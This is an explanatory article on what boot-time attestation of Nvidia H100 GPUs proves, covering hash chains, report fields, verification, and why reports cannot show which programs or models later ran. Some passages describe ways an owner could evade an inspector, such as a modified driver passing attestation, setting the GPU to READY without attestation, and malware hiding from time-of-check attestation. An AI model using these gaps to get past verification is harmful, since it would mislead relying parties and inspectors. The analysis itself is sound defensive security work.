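# What boot-time measurement can and cannot show about an AI accelerator's later computation

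## What a measured boot records and what it leaves open

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the large matrix calculations behind neural networks. Most accelerators in data centres are graphics processing units (GPUs). A GPU depends on firmware, the low-level software that starts the chip, sets its operating mode and manages its parts while other programs run. Anyone who controls the firmware controls much of what the chip does, so manufacturers let outsiders check it remotely. On request, the chip returns an attestation report, which is a set of measurements signed with a key held in the hardware. Each measurement is a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint computed from data) of a component the chip loaded or of a configuration value.

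Engineers call the procedure remote attestation. It is older than AI accelerators, and laptops, phones and servers use it too. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out its vocabulary for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. In one of its examples, a bank's server will not transact with another machine until it has evidence of that machine's good state. The bank is the relying party, meaning whoever reads an attestation report and uses it to make a decision. With AI hardware, the decision may be whether to send a secret model to a rented GPU, or whether to believe a company's account of how it used its chips. The difficulty in both cases is that the chip takes its measurements while it starts up, before the computation that the relying party cares about.

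### Secure boot and measured boot

Secure boot and measured boot are different start-up processes. In secure boot, the manufacturer signs each piece of firmware, and the chip checks the signature before running it. If the check fails, start-up stops. According to Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), secure boot on the company's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, which include the H100 (a Hopper GPU), allows only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Hardware mechanisms then block changes to that firmware until the next reset.

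Measured boot records a hash of each component as the machine loads it, but doesn't block any of them. *Secure Boot and Authenticated Boot Processes*, which uses the older name "authenticated boot", describes a platform that can end up in any state, as long as the record shows which one. A hostile bootloader would therefore run on a machine that had only measured boot, but its hash would be in the record. Secure boot would have stopped the bootloader, but without giving a remote observer any evidence that it had. The signatures that secure boot checks are also less specific than hashes. An old firmware version with a known vulnerability still carries the manufacturer's valid signature, but its hash differs from that of the repaired version.

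Many devices combine secure boot with measured boot. NVIDIA's *fTPM Boot Flow* describes a process in which each boot component both verifies and measures the next, though it covers the company's small Jetson computers and not its data-centre GPUs. The module that stores the measurements is software that has not yet started when boot begins, so the early components write their measurements to a log, and the module takes over the entries once it starts. Those early measurements can therefore be trusted only as far as the code that wrote them, and secure boot is the reason to trust that code.

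### How the hashes build up

A record of this kind is useless if later software can rewrite it. On PCs and servers the usual safe place is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component with special registers for measurements. As Microsoft's *Measured boot and host attestation* explains for the servers of its Azure cloud, the TPM allows only two operations on these registers: read and extend. Nobody can simply write a value. To extend a register is to compute

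new = H(old || measurement)

where H is a hash function and || means writing one value after the other. If the register starts at zero and the machine loads three components with measurements m₁, m₂ and m₃, the final value is

R₃ = H( H( H(0 || m₁) || m₂ ) || m₃ ).

In Birkholz and colleagues' example, code in read-only memory hashes the bootloader and then starts it. The bootloader does the same for the operating-system kernel, and the kernel can do the same for an application. Each stage measures the next before handing over control, because a malicious component that measured itself could submit any hash. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the relying party has to take the manufacturer's word for it.

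In a toy version, every value is a two-digit number, and H(x) is the remainder when x is divided by 97. Suppose someone changes one byte of the bootloader, so that its measurement becomes 58 instead of 42.

| Component | Original measurement | Register afterwards | Measurement after the change | Register afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootloader | 42 | H(0042) = 42 | 58 | H(0058) = 58 |
| Kernel | 17 | H(4217) = 46 | 17 | H(5817) = 94 |
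| Application | 63 | H(4663) = 07 | 63 | H(9463) = 54 |

The final value changes from 07 to 54 even though the kernel and the application are the same in both runs. The value also depends on load order, so loading the kernel before the bootloader with the original measurements gives 51.

The toy example also shows why H has to be a cryptographic hash. If an altered bootloader has left the register at 94, an attacker can work out that a final measurement of 16 would return it to 07, the value for an unaltered boot, since 9416 divided by 97 leaves a remainder of 7. With a real function such as SHA-256, whose output is 256 bits long, nobody knows a practical way to find such a measurement. Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, call extending one-way in this sense, since software can add to the history but cannot remove anything from it.

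### From the record to a signed report

The final register value means little by itself, so the machine usually sends along a log of the individual measurements. The relying party repeats the chain of hashes from the log and sees whether it arrives at the same number. Other devices report their measurements separately. In either case a key that ordinary software on the device cannot read signs the result, together with a nonce, a random number that the relying party has just sent:

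report = (nonce, measurements, Sign(nonce || measurements)).

The relying party then checks that the signature verifies under a public key that the manufacturer has certified as belonging to one of its chips, that the nonce is the one it sent, and that the measurements agree with the reference values, which are the expected measurements that the vendor publishes and signs. A policy can require one exact value, but Birkholz and colleagues also allow it to accept any member of a set, so that several firmware versions can pass. They assign the checking to a separate role, the verifier, and the decision to the relying party, but one machine can do both. In Azure, Microsoft cuts off a server that fails, investigates, and lets it rejoin only after repair.

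Suppose that every check succeeds, that the signing key has never leaked, and that the code at the bottom of the chain is sound. The relying party then knows four things:

- A genuine device of the stated make signed the report. Whether this is one particular device depends on the certificate. Birkholz and colleagues warn that a company may not want every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer on its network.
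- The device loaded firmware identical, byte for byte, to a version the vendor has published.
- The measured configuration values were the expected ones. Microsoft, for instance, checks that its production servers start with debugging switched off, because a debugger can open up memory.
- The device signed the report after the relying party chose the nonce.

This is a lot of information, but nearly all of it concerns the start-up. In the documentation for its attestation service, Intel promises proof that a platform "booted in a trustworthy state", and the past tense correctly limits that promise to the boot.

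The report does not show which programs the chip ran later. Nertney and Mandakolathur's start-up sequence lets GPU programs, the code that runs on the chip's compute units, begin only after attestation succeeds, so training programs run after the check by design. The chain of measurements could be extended to applications, as in the kernel example, but it would still not cover their inputs. The same training program may run for an hour or for three months, depending on the data and settings it receives.

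A match shows that the chip has the vendor's firmware, including any bugs in it. Discovering a vulnerability doesn't change the hash, so reports from before and after the discovery contain the same one. The vendor can withdraw the reference value so that relying parties can reject that version, but this helps only once the vulnerability is known. Reporting also carries a small risk, because an attacker who learns of a weak firmware version can choose targets more easily, as Birkholz and colleagues observe.

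Third, a measured boot does not record changes to memory after loading. A hash covers the bytes as they were when the machine computed it, so the register stays the same if an intruder later exploits a flaw to rewrite them. Nvidia claims more than measured boot alone could guarantee. Nertney and Mandakolathur conclude from signature checks and the hardware lock that the GPU "will always run only authenticated and uncorrupted firmware". If the lock works, it prevents direct replacement of firmware code. But the hash does not show whether the lock works, and firmware also acts on commands and data in memory that has to stay writable. Microsoft similarly notes that secure boot on its servers covers the boot sequence, and that drivers and other privileged programs that load afterwards need a separate policy.

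### The gap in time, and what a nonce does about it

Measured boot leaves a time-of-check to time-of-use (TOCTOU) gap, which means the system can change after someone checks it and before, or while, someone relies on it. *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation* (De Oliveira Nunes and Rattanavipanon, 2020) studies this gap in very small devices, such as the sensors that measure a city's energy use. Suppose the operator attests each sensor once a day. Malware can falsify readings all day and restore the correct software just before the check. It does not need to know the schedule, because the request arrives over a network it can watch, and it can erase itself when it sees the request coming.

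Those sensors hash their current memory each time they receive a request, so the malware has to erase its traces. A device that only signs measurements saved at boot is easier to fool, because malware that arrives after start-up can stay in memory without changing the next report.

In their literature review, *Remote Attestation*, Banks, Kisiel and Korsholm (2020) call nonces the countermeasure commonly used against time-of-check to time-of-use attacks, but their worked example supports this only for replay attacks. In the example, an attacker requests a report from a device while it is still clean, keeps the answer, infects the device, and hands over the old answer when the real request comes. The old answer would look valid without a nonce, but the nonce makes it fail because it does not contain the number that the relying party has just picked.

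A nonce does not stop the other attacks that Banks and colleagues describe under the same heading. In one, a compromised device keeps a copy of the correct code and presents it for checking while executing something else. The nonce arrives with the request, so the device can then hash it together with the clean copy. Only isolating the measuring code and its key from the rest of the device prevents this. In another, the attacker changes code after it has loaded into memory and before it runs, which the nonce does nothing to prevent. The IETF draft *Freshness for Evidence in CSRs* (2026), which covers attestation in certificate requests, describes nonces more narrowly and, on this point, better, as a common way of establishing freshness.

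Even freshness needs care, because the signature and the measurements can have very different ages. Say a GPU server boots on Monday at 9:00. On Thursday at 14:00 the relying party sends a nonce, and two seconds later it has a valid report. The signature is at most two seconds old. The measurements are seventy-seven hours old. Birkholz and colleagues mention this very case, of values that a device saves at boot and signs only when a nonce arrives, and they give the calculation that a careful reader of the report would need:

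age of the measurements ≤ (time report checked − time nonce sent) + (time signed − time measured).

The relying party can time the first bracket on its own clock, but it has to get the timing of the second from the device. That timing is useful only if the relying party already trusts the device to report the time accurately.

Boot measurements do not show the device's state at a later time. Birkholz and colleagues note that this state may change immediately after the device produces its evidence, and a freshness rule can only ensure that the evidence is as recent as the relying party requires. If the device only signs stored boot values, sending a new nonce every minute would reveal a restart into different firmware, because a restart produces new measurements, but it would not reveal an intrusion that happened without a restart. Detecting such an intrusion requires measuring the running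 system again.

### Two relying parties

How much the gap matters depends on who is relying on the report and whom they distrust. One such party is the cloud customer who rents a GPU to work on private data or a valuable model and distrusts the host, which includes the server's operating system, its administrators, and the hypervisor (the software that divides the server among customers). Nertney and Mandakolathur write for this reader. Nvidia's stated aim is to keep the host from reading or altering the customer's code and data, with the help of a CPU that isolates the customer's virtual machine. The customer chooses which programs will run, so they don't need a report to identify them. The customer can also withhold the data until the report passes verification.

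The other is an inspector, perhaps from a regulator or a treaty body, who wants to know whether a company has kept to a rule about AI training and who distrusts the chip's owner. The owner picks the programs, so the inspector wants to learn about the later programs, which the customer can take for granted. The inspector probably has no data to withhold, and a good result at one moment is not enough, since the rule may cover months of computation. Banks and colleagues note that most attestation protocols treat a device that does not answer as compromised. But an owner can always say that a chip was switched off or broken.

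Some existing uses of attestation treat the device's owner as a possible attacker. Birkholz and colleagues point to phones and login devices, whose users must not be able to extract the signing key and forge evidence. They also caution that physical possession makes a number of attacks possible, so people may trust a device on their own premises but not the same device on somebody else's. The highest level on their scale of protection is hardware that resists an attacker who opens the chip, disturbs its power supply or clock, or reads secrets from its power consumption. An inspector facing a determined owner would want that level. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, Nvidia's confidential-computing design covers basic physical attacks, such as tapping the connections between chips, but sophisticated ones are out of scope.

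## The H100's attestation report, field by field

Nvidia combines secure boot with measured boot on the H100. Most of the firmware involved is closed, so outsiders have had to infer the details from the messages that pass in and out of the chip. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, did this on a server with eight H100s. They attached one GPU to a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host. They added logging to the open-source parts of Nvidia's software, captured attestation reports and certificates, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents. Their account and Nvidia's documents are enough to follow one GPU from power-on to a passed attestation check, although a few steps remain guesswork.

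### From power-on to running firmware

Someone first has to switch on GPU confidential computing, the mode in which the GPU blocks host access to its memory and encrypts its traffic with the confidential VM. A small memory chip attached to the GPU stores the setting, which takes effect at the next reset.

Up to four small processors then start in turn. A respondent gave the order in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* On boards that have an external root of trust, it starts first. This separate security chip, which Gu and colleagues identify as Microchip's CEC1736, controls the flash memory that stores the GPU's firmware. It authenticates and loads the firmware of the FSP (Foundation Security Processor), and the FSP's read-only boot code authenticates the same firmware again. The GSP (GPU System Processor),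 which runs the chip's control software, starts next. SEC2, which decrypts and verifies incoming data in confidential mode, starts last.

The step from the FSP to the GSP is the best documented, because the GPU driver takes part in it and is partly open source. The driver is Nvidia's software that runs in the operating-system kernel on the CPU and controls the GPU. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, the FSP starts as soon as the GPU has power, and it has finished its own secure boot by the time the driver loads. The driver waits for the FSP, then sends it a single message containing the memory address and SHA-384 hash of a small piece of GSP firmware called the FMC, along with a signature, a public key and some start-up settings. The FSP verifies the signature and starts the FMC, which then authenticates and starts the much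 larger control program, GSP-RM.

In that message, the driver supplies the public key as well as the signature, so the FSP must have a way to confirm that the key belongs to Nvidia. Otherwise an attacker could sign altered firmware with their own key and supply the matching public key. The chip presumably compares the key with a value fixed in the hardware, but the kernel documentation doesn't describe this step.

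| Processor | Source of its firmware | What authenticates it |
|---|---|---|
| External root of trust (if present) | Its own chip | Its own read-only code |
| FSP | Flash memory | The external root of trust, and the FSP's read-only code |
| GSP | Files that the GPU driver supplies | The FSP checks the FMC, and the FMC checks GSP-RM |
| SEC2 | Undocumented | Probably the GSP |

The firmware in flash is called the VBIOS. The GSP's firmware comes with the driver. The FMC is a prebuilt binary inside the driver's source code, and GSP-RM is a file that the driver's installer puts in a system directory. This lets Nvidia update the GSP's firmware without rewriting the flash. A large part of the GPU's firmware therefore comes from a disk on the CPU's side each time the chip starts, which affects how people read the report.

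The last row of the table is partly inference. Gu and colleagues write that the GSP verifies and boots SEC2, but they could not see how it does this, and they don't know how SEC2 receives its firmware or updates. They suppose that Nvidia signs the firmware and that the GSP checks the signature with a public key held in the chip.

Gu and colleagues had better evidence for the firewall that restricts the host's access in confidential mode. They wrote a program that read the GPU's 16-megabyte window of control registers, four bytes at a time, on one H100 in ordinary mode and one in confidential mode. In ordinary mode, 7.94% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned a non-zero value, and most of the rest returned errors. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned non-zero values. Nvidia has not published the purpose of these locations, and Gu and colleagues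 ask the company to explain why the host still needs to see them.

### The signing key

The report is only as good as the key that signs it. During manufacture Nvidia burns a device identity key, different for every chip, into fuses in the silicon. The chip does not sign reports with this key directly. It derives an attestation key from the fused secret and from measurements of its firmware, roughly

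attestation key = derive(fused secret, H(firmware)).

Security engineers know this approach from DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), an industry standard. If anyone changes a byte of the firmware that enters the calculation, the chip derives a different key. The attestation key's certificate contains a firmware identifier (FWID), and the verifier checks that it matches the one in the report. In such a design, an attacker who extracts the attestation key through a bug in one firmware version doesn't obtain the key that the chip derives after an update. The stolen key can still sign reports about the old version, so relying parties have to stop accepting that version.

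It is unclear which processor signs the report. Gu and colleagues, relying on Nvidia's patents, say that only SEC2 can read the fused key and that SEC2 generates the report. They also mention a 2023 conference talk that assigned attestation to the FSP. The forum respondent instead said that one partition of the GSP's firmware handles the messages and another signs them. In a separate thread, *About CE and SEC2*, a user asked about SEC2 and was told that Nvidia does not document it further.

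Some of this confusion may come from changes between chip generations. The boot chain began at SEC2 on Ampere, the generation before Hopper, but on Hopper SEC2 plays no part in starting the GSP. Gu and colleagues consider the choice between the FSP and SEC2 irrelevant to security, since the design trusts both. That is reasonable for a customer who trusts all of Nvidia's firmware equally, but the choice would matter to anyone working out what an attacker gains from a bug in one processor. The GSP takes commands from the driver, and Gu and colleagues extracted the codes for 1,588 of them from Nvidia's development kit. If the GSP also signs reports, only the barrier between its partitions separates that large command interface from the signing key.

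### What the report contains

The report follows SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), an industry protocol that devices use to authenticate themselves to each other. Nvidia's documentation for its verification tool identifies the report as an SPDM 1.1 measurement response. Software in the virtual machine generates a nonce of 32 bytes and hands it to the driver, the driver passes the request to the GPU, and the signed answer comes back the same way. The verifier works with these parts:

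- the nonce from the request
- 64 measurement records, each with an index, a type, a size and a value
- an "opaque" block, which is SPDM's term for data in the vendor's own format, and which here includes the driver and VBIOS versions
- a signature made with the attestation key

The driver carries the report but can't alter it without breaking the signature.

Along with firmware code, the 64 records cover fuse settings and selected hardware registers that show whether the chip entered confidential mode properly. Hashing every register and all of the GPU's memory would capture more of its state, but the contents vary too much for anyone to publish expected values. Some records log security events or the user's own settings, and these have no reference value either.

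Nvidia's reference files label the entries Measurement_1, Measurement_2 and so on, without naming the component each one covers. A relying party can therefore check that a record has the value Nvidia expected, but can't easily tell what Nvidia measured.

### Checking it

The relying party can run NVIDIA's verifier inside the virtual machine or send the report to the company's cloud service, which returns a signed result. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes the two online services that verification uses, one to supply the reference files (RIMs) and one to report whether a certificate has been revoked. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the individual results, which cover checks on the signer, the reference files, and the measurements.

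To check the signer, the verifier starts with a chain of certificates from the GPU. According to Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide*, verification fails unless there are exactly five. The chain links the attestation key to a root certificate that comes with the verifier's software. The verifier confirms that each signature is valid and that no certificate has expired, then queries Nvidia's server to check whether any have been revoked. The query includes its own nonce so that an answer from before a revocation can't be replayed. If Nvidia has revoked one of the GPU's certificates, the guide recommends that the user stop using the device and get a replacement.

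After checking the report's signature and nonce, the verifier uses the version numbers to fetch two reference files, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, since Nvidia releases these separately. The verifier checks each file's own signature and certificates in the same way. Under the guide, a driver or VBIOS is unusable once the certificate behind its reference file has been revoked, so Nvidia can withdraw a flawed release by revoking that certificate.

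Each reference file marks some of the 64 indexes as active. The measurements pass if

report[i] = reference[i] for every index i active in either file.

The two files must not cover the same index. Suppose the VBIOS file covers indexes 2 and 9 and the driver file covers index 5 (the numbers are invented). The verifier compares records 2, 5 and 9 and ignores the rest. A wrong value in record 9 makes the whole attestation fail, and a verifier can include index 9 in the error message. The user could then trace the error to the VBIOS file but would still have to ask Nvidia what record 9 measures.

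The version numbers determine which files the verifier fetches, so a match with the file for driver 550.90.07 shows only that the GPU firmware is from that release. A later release may have fixed a serious flaw, so unless Nvidia has revoked the older file, the relying party has to set its own minimum version. It should also check the two results in Nvidia's list that show whether secure boot was on and whether debugging was enabled.

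The relying party depends on Nvidia for nearly every part of this procedure. Nvidia makes the chip, writes the firmware, publishes the reference values and answers the revocation queries. If the relying party uses the cloud service, Nvidia also verifies the report. Running the verifier locally removes only that last dependency.

### Setting the GPU to READY

A GPU in confidential mode does not accept work until someone sets its state to READY. Nvidia's documentation for its current attestation software says that the GPU does not become READY automatically after attestation, so the user or the cloud's control software must run `nvidia-smi conf-compute -srs 1`. The older verification tool can set the state itself based on the attestation result, but according to Nvidia's installation notes it then needs administrator rights. Google Cloud tells customers to run the command after each reboot,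 just after checking that confidential mode is on.

These instructions qualify the claim by Nertney and Mandakolathur that GPU programs can run only after attestation succeeds. Verification takes place outside the GPU, in the virtual machine or in Nvidia's cloud. None of the documents describes the GPU requiring proof that verification succeeded before it accepts the READY command. Whether attestation comes first seems to depend on whoever administers the virtual machine.

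A cloud customer has no reason to mind this, since the customer is the administrator and would be cheating only themselves by skipping the check. It matters to an inspector, because the hardware's owner could apparently set a GPU to READY after a failed attestation or without attempting one. A GPU that is running programs has therefore not necessarily passed attestation, and the inspector has to see a report and verify it independently.

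### The modified driver that passed

In early 2025, a user of Nvidia's developer forum modified one of the kernel modules that make up Nvidia's driver for an unrelated investigation. The user compiled and loaded the module, and verification still passed. The user had assumed that the "driver" measurements the verifier reports on were hashes of these modules, which is the most common misunderstanding about this report. The user then asked where the measurements came from in a post titled *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*

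The respondent explained that the GPU's small processors run firmware from two places, the flash memory and the driver. The "driver" measurements are the GPU's hashes of the firmware that the driver delivers. The driver itself runs on the CPU, and Nvidia's attestation does not directly check it. The user also asked whether one could reproduce the measurements without querying the GPU, and the reply did not offer a way to do so.

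The result depends on which files someone changes. If they edit the GSP firmware on the disk, its signature no longer matches and the firmware does not start. If they install an older, complete driver release, its firmware has a valid signature and starts normally, and the report can match the reference file for that release. If they edit only the kernel module, as the user did, the GPU still receives exactly the firmware that Nvidia published, so all 64 records and the version number can stay the same.

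It was one informal test by one person, but the result is what we would expect from the design, and work by Gu and colleagues suggests the same thing. They added their own logging code to Nvidia's open-source driver and used it to follow the start-up of an H100 in confidential mode. They do not say whether verification passed with those changes, but the GPU evidently worked with a driver that Nvidia had not published.

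The driver sends the GPU its commands and holds the keys that protect traffic between the two, so a malicious driver could expose a customer's data without affecting the GPU's attestation report. An owner could also alter the driver to give an inspector false figures for how busy the GPU had been, without changing any of the GPU's measurements. The forum user concluded that the CPU's attestation would have to cover the driver, which is one of the main reasons for pairing the GPU with a confidential VM.

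### The repaired GPU that failed

Attestation can also fail on a GPU that nobody has attacked. Nvidia describes such a case in an advisory about HBM3, the stacked memory in its Hopper GPUs. If a memory channel is faulty, Nvidia's diagnostics can permanently deactivate it by programming fuses, so the GPU keeps working and the customer does not have to return it. But the fuse change alters the measurements, and with driver versions before 550.127.05, the verifier reports the new, legitimate values as a mismatch.

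The advisory lists five affected driver versions and recommends upgrading. It adds that customers who see the failure before they upgrade can show the advisory to their security teams to confirm that a known hardware change caused it. However, the advisory can't confirm the cause on any particular machine. It shows only that a repair might explain a mismatch, and tampering would produce the same general kind of error message. Upgrading is a better test, since a repaired GPU should pass afterwards.

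The *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* gives harsher advice for the same symptom. The possible causes it lists include unsupported versions and DevTools mode, a setting for software developers that leaves encryption on but re-enables the GPU's performance counters. If the mismatch persists in production mode with supported versions, the guide tells the user to stop using the system and find a replacement. A user with one of the affected drivers who followed that advice might have discarded a GPU that Nvidia had repaired to avoid replacing it.

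The HBM3 case shows that a mismatch gives an inspector reason to investigate but doesn't prove that the owner cheated. An owner who had tampered with a GPU could blame a repair. The inspector could ask for the upgrade and a second report, but this works only if Nvidia has already found the harmless cause and published reference values that allow for it.

### What the report covers

The omissions in the table below result mostly from where and when the GPU takes its measurements. In another forum thread, *Can H100/H200 CC attestation give us info about which specific process ran…*, a user asked whether attestation could identify the program or model running on the GPU at a given time, but the published checks include no field for this.

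| Subject | Covered? | Basis or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the GPU | Yes | A key unique to the chip, certified by Nvidia |
| Firmware in flash (VBIOS) | Yes | Comparison with the VBIOS reference file |
| GPU firmware delivered by the driver | Yes | Comparison with the driver reference file |
| Fuse settings, including deactivated memory channels | Yes | A legitimate repair can cause a mismatch |
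| Confidential mode and debug settings | Yes | Selected registers and status values |
| Age of the signature | Yes | The nonce, which does not date the measurements |
| GPU driver on the CPU | Version number only | A modified driver can pass |
| Virtual machine, host and CPU | No | These need the CPU's own attestation |
| GPU programs, models and data | No | They load after the measurements |
| Later changes to firmware in memory | No | The stored hashes stay the same |
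| NVSwitch chips between GPUs | No | The switches have separate attestation reports |
| Physical location of the GPU | No | The report has no field for it |

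## GPU programs loaded after attestation

### From the application to the chip

A GPU program starts out as data on the CPU's side of the machine. To run a language model, someone starts an ordinary application on the CPU, and the application calls CUDA, Nvidia's platform for general computing on GPUs. *WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes how the application reserves GPU memory, copies the input data into it, launches GPU programs and reads back the results. Each program usually does one small job, such as multiplying two matrices, so a language model needs a great many launches to produce a single answer.

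Programmers typically write GPU programs in C or C++, and a compiler translates them in two stages. The first produces PTX, an intermediate language not tied to one chip. The second turns PTX into SASS, the native instructions of a particular kind of GPU. A developer can run the second stage in advance or leave it to Nvidia's software on the user's machine, which runs it when the application launches the program. The application's file stores the compiler's output in a container called a fatbin. At launch, the CUDA software picks the version that suits the GPU, copies it to GPU memory and submits a launch command.

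*Revealing NVIDIA Closed-Source Driver Command Streams for CPU-GPU Runtime Behavior Insight* (2026) reconstructs how such commands reach the chip. The software on the CPU writes the commands into a stretch of memory called a pushbuffer and adds an 8-byte entry with the pushbuffer's address to a queue. It then writes to a "doorbell", which alerts the GPU to new work. The researchers intercepted the doorbell write and found only the number of a channel in it. To see the commands, they first had to locate the newest entry in that channel's queue:

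entry address = start of queue + (latest position − 1) × 8 bytes.

If the latest position is 5, the newest entry begins 32 bytes after the start of the queue. The researchers followed the address in that entry to the pushbuffer and decoded its contents, which in one example were the commands for a 64-megabyte copy.

Secure boot checks Nvidia's signature on firmware, but GPU programs go through no equivalent check. Lindenmeier and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, write that the CUDA software does not verify that the program it sends is the one the application was meant to run. Requiring signatures would be commercially awkward because customers write their own programs. Nertney and Mandakolathur list running existing code unchanged in confidential mode as a goal. Nvidia never sees most of the programs its customers write, so it couldn't publish reference values for them.

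### Encryption on the way in

GPU confidential computing protects this path from the host. At start-up, the GPU driver and the GSP agree on a master secret and derive session keys from it. Gu and colleagues list 32 such keys for the H100's eight logical copy engines, the parts of the GPU that move data in and out of its memory. A program then seems to travel as follows:

1. The CUDA software inside the confidential VM encrypts the program with a session key and computes an integrity tag.
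2. It places both in a bounce buffer, a region of memory that the host can read.
3. A copy engine fetches them, computes the tag again with its own copy of the key, and reports an error if the two tags differ.
4. If they agree, the decrypted program goes into a protected region of GPU memory that the host cannot reach.
5. The compute units run the program from that region.

There is good evidence that data, commands and GPU programs all travel encrypted. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud (2023) say so in *Hopper Confidential Computing*, a joint Nvidia and Microsoft talk. The exact route programs take is less certain because the CUDA software is closed-source. Gu and colleagues watched it request keys for the copy engines and for SEC2, but could not see how it used them. In what they call a reasoned speculation, the copy engines carry large items such as programs and model weights, while SEC2 fetches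 small ones such as a program's arguments and launch settings.

They also found gaps in a related path that moves data automatically between CPU and GPU memory. Some of SEC2's queue entries were unprotected in shared memory, where a hostile host might redirect them to other commands. Signatures on the commands may still stop that attack.

People can easily confuse the integrity tag with a measurement, since both are short values computed from the program. Roughly,

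tag = T(session key, message counter, encrypted program)

measurement = H(program).

Only someone with the session key can check a tag, so a tag would not help an inspector even if the GPU kept it. Because the counter changes with every message, the encrypted bytes and the tag both differ if the VM sends the same program twice, and an inspector who tapped the connection could not recognise a known program from either. A measurement of a program is the same every time, and anyone with a copy of the program can compute it.

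The tag also protects whatever the VM sends. If the host alters one byte of an inference program on its way to the GPU, the tags don't match and decryption fails. But if the VM's administrator replaces the inference program with a training program, the software encrypts and tags the new program correctly and the GPU accepts it. None of the published accounts describes the GPU hashing the decrypted program and adding the result to its attestation report.

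Confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters, which record how heavily a program uses different parts of the chip, because an eavesdropper could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. This is a sensible protection for cloud customers, but it also removes evidence that an inspector might have used to help distinguish training from inference.

### One GPU, morning and afternoon

Suppose an H100 starts in confidential mode at 8:00, passes attestation, and serves a language model with seven billion parameters from 9:00 until noon. This is a realistic use, since *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) measured a throughput loss of 4–8% for Llama 2 models on H100s in confidential mode, and the loss shrank as batches and inputs grew.

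At 13:00 the owner stops the inference server and gives the same GPU a share of a training job. The GPU computes gradients, which are used to adjust the model's weights, and the virtual machine exchanges them with other machines over the network. The owner does not restart the GPU or reload its driver. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud explain that confidential mode permits only one driver load per boot, so reloading the driver would require a reset.

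An inspector asks for a report at 10:00 and another at 15:00, with a new nonce each time. Software in the VM can request a report at any time, so the 15:00 request works during training. The table compares the two reports by the measurement groups that Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud list for the H100.

| Part of the report | Examples of what it covers | 10:00 compared with 15:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The inspector's random number | Different |
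| Signature | The nonce and the measurements | Different, because the nonce is |
| Fixed hardware configuration | Fuses for debugging, firmware revocation and confidential mode | Same |
| Firmware in flash | Signatures of the loaded firmware, start-up data | Same |
| Firmware delivered by the driver | Code for the GPU's small processors | Same |
| Hardware initialisation | Firewalls, state of the debug interfaces | Same |
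| Run-time states | Production or development policy, isolation settings | Same |
| Dynamic states | Engine states set by drivers or other software | No reason to differ, but Nvidia gives few details |
| Reported information | Driver and VBIOS versions, protected memory size, event log | Same, unless the GPU logs an event |

So we should expect only the nonce and the signature to differ, and both would also differ between two reports taken a minute apart during the same job.

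The two rows near the bottom need some caution because the talk says that some measurements are dynamic and can change after boot, but doesn't explain which events change them. For instance, a security event between 10:00 and 15:00 could alter the event log. Starting a different application could conceivably change a dynamic value too, and comparing two captured reports record by record would settle this. But such a change would not identify the application, because the records are unlabelled and a value that varied with each customer's program could not have a fixed reference value.

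The results that Nvidia's verifier returns are no more informative about the workload. None of the 31 detailed entries in Nvidia's current list names a program or model. One entry refers to "runtime measurements", but "runtime" seems to mean the values this particular GPU reported, not measurements of a running program. Elsewhere the list uses "runtime" for values that are compared with the "golden" ones Nvidia published.

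A hardware repair, by contrast, does appear in the attestation report, as in NVIDIA's HBM3 case. An idle GPU with one repaired memory channel can produce a different report from its neighbour. Two identical GPUs can produce matching reports even when one is answering chat messages and the other is training a model.

### A claim that the report includes program hashes

Some descriptions of the H100 contradict this. Phala's *Secure, Privacy & Verifiable LLMs with GPU TEEs is Alive on OpenRouter!* (2025) announces a service that runs language models on confidential hardware. The post says that the GPU's report contains a "loaded GPU program hash" and, further down, that it includes hashes of "loaded model code or CUDA kernel binaries". If that were true, the reports from 10:00 and 15:00 would differ, and an inspector could compare their hashes with those of known programs.

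Nvidia's own account does not support Phala's claim. Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's table has no group for user programs or models. Phala describes the report as a "cryptographically signed set of measurements". The same phrase appears in an Nvidia blog post about the H100, at the end of a sequence that begins with secure and measured boot, with no mention of a program hash. Phala may have misread the entry for code delivered by the driver, which is Nvidia's firmware, not the customer's programs.

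Phala's wider argument could still hold, since its service also uses the CPU's attestation. According to the post, the confidential VM's image typically contains the GPU driver, the CUDA libraries, the machine-learning framework and the model files. A client can compare a hash of the expected image with the measurement in the CPU's report. If that measurement covers the model files, replacing the model would change it. The evidence about the model would then come from the CPU, and its reliability would depend on how the VM measures its files. A client who relied on Phala's description and checked only the GPU's report would learn nothing about which model had answered.

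### What a program hash would settle

Nvidia could in principle add such a hash, and researchers have built systems that check GPU programs as they load. Lindenmeier and colleagues describe an attacker who patches a GPU program on disk or in the CPU's memory before it is copied to the GPU, and a hash taken after the change would expose this. A hash could also help an inspector, because training jobs normally load some programs that an inference server has no use for, such as those that update the weights. Finding one of these on a supposed inference machine would be a good reason to ask questions.

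Not finding one would be much weaker evidence, because training and inference rely on the same basic operation. A simple layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs X by its weights W:

Y = XW.

Training does this too. It then works out the error E in the layer's output, computes a gradient G, and adjusts the weights by a small multiple η of the gradient, where η is the learning rate:

G = XᵀE

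new W = W − ηG.

A layer with two inputs, 1 and 2, and two weights, 3 and 4, outputs 1 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 11. If the correct answer is 10, the error is 1 and the gradient is (1 × 1, 2 × 1) = (1, 2). With a learning rate of 0.1, the new weights are 2.9 and 3.8, and the output moves to 10.5, closer to the correct answer.

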